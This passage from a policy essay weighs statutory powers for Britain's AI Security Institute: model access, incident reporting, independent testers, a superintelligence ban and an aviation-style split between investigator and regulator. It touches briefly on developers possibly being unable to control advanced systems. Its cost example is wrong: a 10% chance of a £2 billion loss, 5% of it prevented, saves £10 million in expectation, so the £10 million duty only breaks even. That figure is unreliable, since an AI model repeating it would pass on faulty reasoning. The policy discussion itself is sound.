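Critics can reply that a British law may give AISI less access to models than it has now. Companies share unreleased models, and sometimes versions with the safeguards switched off, because AISI finds flaws that they want to fix. If the same staff could impose penalties, a company might send only what the law required, after its lawyers had checked it. The company could also launch later in Britain or not at all. A British law would not override an American instruction to withhold a model, so it might not have prevented the September interruption.

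Another risk is that reporting laws define incidents too narrowly. California's law, for example, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. When a law lists only past dangers, officials can wrongly assume that they would hear about new ones.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could strengthen its position without legislation by relying less on privileged access. They propose that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers, and lead research on verification and on ways to trace what AI agents do. Several other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect. These are good ideas, and they would leave AISI with useful work if a foreign government cut off its access again. But independent testers also need access to the models they test, so the original problem would remain for unreleased systems.

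Others think access and reporting are far from enough. The PoliticsHome opinion article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argues that Britain must prepare for the possibility that even developers cannot reliably control the most advanced systems. If they cannot, better tests would measure the danger more accurately but would not reduce it. However, a ban would need the agreement of the United States and China, whereas Britain can pass a reporting law by itself.

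Under the cost test, reporting is the best place to start. If a reporting duty cost £10 million and prevented 5% of a £2 billion loss, it would pay for itself if the loss had a 10% chance of occurring. Blocking a major model could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, so justifying it would require a much higher probability or a much larger possible loss, as well as better evidence than most current tests provide. A power to demand access falls between the two. It would be most useful if Britain agreed it jointly with other large markets, because a company can more easily stay out of one country than ten.

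The institute does not need to hold any of these powers. In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash and recommends changes, while a separate regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, sets and enforces the rules. Pilots and airlines can be more open with investigators who do not punish them. Australia is planning a similar division between its AI Safety Institute and a new regulator. This division protects the institute's working relationship with developers, but it means an urgent warning has to pass through another organisation.
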